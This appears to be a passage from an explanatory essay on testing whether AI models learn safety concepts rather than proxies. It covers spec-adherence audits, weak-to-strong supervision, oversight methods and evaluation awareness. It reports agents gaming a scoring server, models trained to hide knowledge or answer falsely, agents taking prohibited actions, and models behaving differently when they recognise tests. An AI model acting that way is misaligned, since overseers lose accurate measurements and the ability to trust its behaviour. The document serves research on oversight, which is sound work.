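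The two versions were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both could still recall the charter's clauses, and both endorsed it at about the same rate. Interviews would have given a developer little reason to prefer either version, although one nearly always followed the charter and the other had mostly stopped following it.

The effect also occurred in the other direction, but it was weaker. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favoured the charter. The team used a simple task and ran most conditions only once, but found similar sensitivity in three models and with different amounts of reading.

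The experiments also tested whether models can learn a rule from a description instead of demonstrations. The charter has seven clauses that can decide an assignment. The researchers demonstrated five of them in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in documents. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses whether or not they were given the documents. For the other two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Many of the documents contained worked examples, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the examples for these two clauses with general descriptions. Part of the improvement therefore came from the examples in the documents rather than from the explanations.

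The result was more discouraging in a second invented world, where models read about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. The models then trained on code that demonstrated only half of the language's unusual rules. During this training, models of all three sizes used the other rules less. The code examples may have taught them that only the demonstrated rules mattered.

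Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between text and behaviour. When a Gemma model practised the shipping task for rewards and reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down the crews, then chose the cheapest. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Other teams have found that the influence of documents fades with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model values, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. After both copies were trained further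 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, they scored about the same on average in realistic tests with tools. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the other.

This seems to contradict the lasting benefit that Kutasov and colleagues reported, but the experiments differed in two important ways. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between good and bad actions but did not teach a specification. OpenAI's later training also included no safety examples, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and could have reinforced what the documents taught. The effect of training on documents may fade unless later training reinforces it, but no experiment has yet varied that factor alone.

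### How closely models follow published specifications

Publishing a specification doesn't show that a model follows it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should also explain how they make sure their models follow it and report how closely the models do. OpenAI has begun to do this. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, and the grader is OpenAI's own model.

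The grader was more accurate when it had both the full specification and a short note for each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case. So even a detailed document needed further interpretation before a capable model could apply it as intended.

Outside researchers have found lower and less even adherence. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 models from six developers against their developers' guidelines. It set the modest standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's guidelines when judged by another of the company's models. It still found gaps of up to 20%.

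Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution and wrote four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that pressed the model to break the rule. They then counted violations of the rules the documents state as firm requirements.

| Model | Violations of its own developer's document | Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec |
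|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.4% | 19.1% |

Part of Anthropic's large lead over OpenAI in the left-hand figures comes from the documents rather than the training. Every model scored better on Claude's Constitution, including models from companies that had written neither document. The right-hand column is the fairer comparison. There, GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules about twice as often as the Claude models did, though it was released well before that version of the Model Spec. On a subset of the prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7% of the firm rules, against 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the Claude models.

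The exact rates depend on the judge. A Claude model judged the main results. When Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI rescore a sample, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Rhodes and Singer also found that extracting a rule tended to remove its qualifications, so models were sometimes tested against a stricter rule than the developer had written. A model that correctly applied an exception could have been counted as breaking the rule, which would make adherence look worse than it was.

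*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* compares what 16 models did as agents in 2026 with their providers' usage policies, which forbid customers to use the models in certain ways. Every model took prohibited actions, from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most of their runs. Usage policies are addressed to customers, so developers may never have trained the models to enforce them, and these figures can't show how well the models learned their specifications. They do show that a company's models may not follow a prohibition just because the company has published it.

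## Tests that could separate the concept from the proxy

To separate the safety concept from a proxy, a test needs cases where the two lead to different verdicts. Someone also has to know the right verdict without relying on the proxy. Counting how often a model breaks its developer's rules doesn't show whether the rules, or the people grading the answers, were right about what is safe.

Ordinary test sets may contain few cases where the concept and the proxy give different labels. Suppose an untrained rater and a pharmacist each judge whether 1,000 answers about medicines are dangerous. They agree on 990, and the pharmacist is right about all 1,000. A model that has perfectly learned the rater's opinions scores 99% against the pharmacist's labels, while a model that has learned which answers are dangerous scores 100%. On the ten disputed answers alone, the first model scores 0% and the second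 scores 100%.

The pharmacist can't write a question about a drug interaction that no pharmacist has discovered. Researchers therefore simulate this ignorance by taking questions with known answers, hiding the answers from whoever supervises the model, and using them only to score the result.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Researchers at OpenAI used a small model in place of a fallible human. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels and scored the student against the correct answers. OpenAI described the question as whether the student would follow its supervisor's "underlying intent".

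For comparison, the team trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The main measure is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor stays at 70% and recovers none of the gap.

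GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a handful of settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on, which is direct evidence that a model can learn what flawed labels were meant to describe.

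The results were much weaker for reward modelling on ChatGPT's comparison data, the task closest to safety training. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels in this task were also human preferences, so even full recovery would have shown only that the student had learned the raters' standard.

Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but a developer would need the hidden answers to know when to stop.

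Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may be because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to reproduce. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, so they could find it much easier to imitate a human supervisor. The pretraining text also included plenty of examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas no such examples exist for recognising a danger that nobody has discovered.

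### Why students surpass their supervisors, and when they don't

A student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and end up at 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that this may be because the two are accurate on different questions. For example, one might be more accurate about heart drugs and the other about kidneys, so that together they cover more than either does alone. If this is right, we should expect less improvement where supervisor and student share a mistake, as they might if the raters and the pretraining text both treat vitamins as harmless.

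Theoretical work depends heavily on what the student is assumed to know already. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the strong model learned the features relevant to each task in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to bring them out. The assumption resembles Wentworth's argument for alignment by default, and it leaves open whether safety is among those features. In a different setting, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that training on weak labels doesn't reliably lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

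The supervisor may also rely on a misleading clue. A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts might judge by the background and mistake a cow on sand for a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this problem in a simplified mathematical model. If unusual cases make up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student surpasses its supervisor once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many labels there are. A supervisor who learned about painkillers from healthy young patients could therefore be a poor teacher for a model that mostly advises older people who take several drugs.

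Results varied widely in later experiments. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that the confidence method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions, 27% on another and −11% on a third, where the student did worse than its supervisor.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student's improvement over its supervisor carries over to other datasets with the same broad aim. A student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Training students to keep their internal representations close to those of the original pretrained model often helped. However, one student trained this way on helpfulness data still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a second helpfulness dataset,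 though 4.69 points above it on a third.

Datasets about harmlessness can follow different policies, so a student that learned the concept from one dataset may still transfer poorly to another. Poor transfer does show that the student hasn't learned a standard that fits every dataset, but someone would need to know which labels are right to tell whether it learned the better standard.

The share of the gap recovered can also be misleading when the gap is tiny. One setting that Le and colleagues tested gave a figure of 1,537.5%. For example, if a supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.5%, the formula gives 1,500%, although the student beats the supervisor by only 1.5 points.

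### Optimising against the hidden answers

Researchers who use hidden answers to choose a method learn something about those answers from the scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They could submit each idea to a server, which scored it against hidden answers. The score was the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days.

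Anthropic then applied the agents' best method to kinds of task the agents hadn't worked on. The method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it tested only one idea with a simple score.

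Some of the agents also gamed the score. One ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually correct. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. An agent that ignores the supervisor can score very well without showing anything about how models learn from flawed labels, so researchers have to inspect the method as well as the score.

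### Models trained to give false answers

Other experiments start with a model that has the right information and gives wrong answers anyway. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, the mistake was to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so the models learned to accept 21 + 13 = 34 for Alice and 21 + 13 = 44 for Bob.

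The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. The training labels fit both "what is true" and "what the model is about to say", because the two are the same on Alice's questions. They differ on Bob's questions, and the researchers know which answer is true and which one the model is about to give.

A probe's score is how often it rates a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Probes on the models' later layers sometimes followed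 the false output instead.

This is good evidence that a model can keep correct information while giving false answers, and that a simple method can sometimes find that information. But the fine-tuning had taught each model both the correct answers and Bob's mistakes, and a name in the prompt marked where the mistakes applied. A chatbot that learned from untrained raters gets no such marker when a question involves a drug interaction the raters have never heard of.

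Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) make similar assumptions in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. In one case, a model answered as though it knew the user was a woman, but denied this when asked. Another AI system, acting as an auditor, tried to discover the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The researchers could check the auditor's guess because they had planted the secret.

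### Finding the truth without labels

If human labels are unreliable, a developer could try to elicit what a model represents without using them. One method looks for answers that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a strong reason to want such a method, because its human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on a task at which pretrained models are much better than people.

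The method also has a limit, which the researchers showed by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Likewise, the model might represent kidney damage very well without its concept of "safe" matching a particular developer's view of acceptable risk.

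In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more prominent to a model than the truth. In one dataset, political statements were labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. The prompt specified which one to classify, but most methods classified political leaning even when told to classify accuracy. In another dataset, the researchers added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem, and performance fell.

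The team also tried training on easy questions with reliable labels, combining this with methods that need no labels, and pooling several predictors. None of these worked reliably. This weakens the hope that safety will be the most natural thing for a model to learn, because something else that fits the task may be more prominent.

One test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but existing methods did significantly worse on this mix than on ordinary test data. A developer who used such a method on safety questions might get a confident verdict on the climber's plan, even though the raters' disagreement about it wasn't factual.

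### Giving the judge more help

Developers can also try to improve the recorded labels by giving the human judges more time, information or help. If the new labels are closer to what the judges would say on full reflection, a test based on them will expose more of the model's mistakes.

Researchers test whether the help works using a design called *sandwiching*. Non-experts judge a model's answers with assistance, and experts who know the subject better than the model check the result. The experts' answers serve the same purpose as the hidden labels in the weak-to-strong experiments.

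In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate between models that had read the story. The debaters could quote the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

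Debate helps less when the judge already has the relevant text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate improved on the judges' unaided answers when only the debaters could see a passage, but the results were mixed on other tasks. Debate is therefore more promising for the ibuprofen answer, where an opponent could quote the warning on the packet, than for questions that require difficult reasoning.

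A model can also criticise a single answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred a model's criticisms of faulty code to human criticisms 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. False reports waste a programmer's time, but they could do more harm in medicine, where an imaginary drug interaction could lead a rater to reject advice that someone needs.

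When no single expert can answer a question, several might each know part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers multiple-choice questions where each option falls within a different specialist's field. A kidney specialist might be able to rule out kidney disease without knowing what the patient does have. Each such answer eliminates one option, and enough of them can be used to estimate a model's accuracy.

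Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and the developer asks a randomly chosen specialist about each case. Among the cases where the specialist answers "no", the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. A correct model never picks it, while a wrong model picks it a third of the time. The model's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of cases in which the specialist ruled out the model's answer)

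If specialists rule out the model's answer in 10% of these cases, its accuracy is about 70%. No specialist had to know the full diagnosis, but each had to be right about her own field, and the correct answer had to be among the four options.

All these methods need someone who can recognise the truth when they see the evidence. Two doctors debating thalidomide in 1960 wouldn't have had that evidence. In the climber's case, there is no answer key to check whether a debate led the raters to the right verdict.

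### Requirements that training left out

A developer can also leave some of the standards that a model should satisfy out of training, then test whether the model satisfies them. *Alignment via Generalization* develops this idea into a theory called *Aligned-PAC learning*, which extends the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory.

In Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement has three parts:

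- a loss, which measures how badly the system does on an example
- a source of data, which supplies examples
- a threshold, which says how high the average loss may be.

One requirement for a medical chatbot might use conversations in which people mention their regular medicines, count each dangerous recommendation as a loss of 1, and allow an average loss of at most 0.01. Another might use requests from worried parents and count needless refusals. A model gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement, so excellent answers to parents can't make up for dangerous ones to people on blood-pressure tablets.

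In the theory, the developer draws the training requirements at random from a larger population. Each requirement has a score. If the average loss is above the threshold, the score is the square of the excess, and otherwise it is 0. The *misalignment gap* measures how far success on the training requirements carries over to the whole population. It is the average score over the population minus the average over the training requirements.

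For a model that is fixed before testing begins, the first theorem says how much testing is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ. The developer should draw N new requirements and test k examples from each, where

N = 8 × log(4 ÷ δ) ÷ ε², and k = 1 ÷ ε

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, N is 8 × log(80) ÷ 0.01 = 3,505.6, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. The developer also has to make the same number of checks on the training requirements, choosing them at random and using new examples. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

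The error in each average has two sources. With 3,506 requirements, chance variation in which ones the developer draws adds at most 0.025. Using only ten examples per requirement adds at most 1 ÷ (4 × 10), also 0.025. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two averages is within 0.1 of its true value.

An error of 0.1 can conceal large violations because the scores are squares. Suppose a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on every other requirement in a very large population. For example, it might give dangerous advice in 31% of conversations where the limit is 1%. The gap is then about 0.09, which this test might not distinguish from 0. Reducing the error, ε, to 0.01 would require 350,563 new requirements and about 70 million examples. A more elaborate method in the paper makes the number of examples grow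 with 1 ÷ ε² instead of 1 ÷ ε³, and the paper proves that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

A developer who only wants to know whether serious violations are rare needs much less testing. Testing 60 random requirements with 35 examples each takes 2,100 examples. If a model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of the population of requirements, the chance that it passes all 60 checks is at most 5%. A good model might still fail by chance, especially if its loss is close to a threshold.

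### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the population of requirements the developer draws from. If a requirement makes up a share p of that population, breaking it completely can add at most p to the average score. If nobody thinks of the requirement, p is 0, and a model can violate it every time without changing the score.

In 1960, a chatbot that recommended thalidomide could have satisfied thousands of requirements about overdoses, alcohol and drowsiness. It would even have satisfied a general requirement such as "don't injure the baby", because doctors would have had to measure the loss using their own judgement of which drugs injure babies.

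Choosing the population of requirements also involves value judgements. A developer who includes many requirements about respecting adults' choices will get a different verdict on the climber's plan than one who includes many about preventing deaths, and the theorem applies equally to both. *Alignment via Generalization* suggests having an AI agent propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warns that the agent might have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

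Even without the theorem, holding back some requirements can expose a model that has learned only its training tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, and that the best methods also worked on tests withheld from Claude. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers, who had at most eight hours. Success on the withheld tests makes it less likely that Claude had just exploited the ones it could see. But the withheld tests weren't drawn at random from everything people want from a model, so they can't support a guarantee like Aligned-PAC's.

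### Observing harm after release

Once people use a model, injuries can reveal its mistakes, as birth defects revealed that thalidomide was harmful. If the woman who took ibuprofen goes to hospital, a blood test can show that her kidneys are failing, even if every rater approved the advice.

Such evidence may take a long time to appear. By the time vitamin B6 has damaged someone's nerves, the developer may have replaced the chatbot. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but users could notice the flattery by reading the answers, which they couldn't have done with kidney damage.

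Detecting rare harms also requires a lot of data. If an answer injures one user in 10,000, a developer has to follow about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. The developer would need to know what happened to those users after they closed the chat, which normally requires their consent and access to medical records.

Seeing an injury doesn't show what caused it. Suppose 1% of people with a certain condition develop kidney problems without a chatbot's advice, and 1.2% develop them with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a randomised trial would need about 43,000 people in each group. Without random assignment, the people who asked the chatbot might have been sicker to begin with. Thalidomide was easier to identify as a cause of harm because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare.

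Relying on deployment data also poses a moral problem, because the data shows a harm only after people have been hurt. Developers can limit the harm by releasing a model to a small group first, but rare harms are less likely to appear in a small group.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests before release are meant to predict how a model will behave afterwards. They may not if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more questions of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

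Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks and real conversations, and asked models whether each one was a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, so current ones may well do better.

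The experiment shows that models often have the information they need to recognise a test. The models were told to look for tests, so it doesn't show that they do so unprompted or that doing so changes their behaviour. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to go further by investigating their test's scorer.

Even a well-designed test can be unreliable if the model recognises it as a test. The Aligned-PAC theorem assumes that test examples come from the data source named in the requirement. If the requirement concerns real patients but the developer tests with invented ones, a model that can distinguish them can pass every check and still give real patients dangerous advice. Replaying real conversations, with users' permission, would make tests harder to recognise. But someone would still have to determine which of the model's answers were safe, and they couldn't do that from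 the original users' later health, because those users had acted on different answers.
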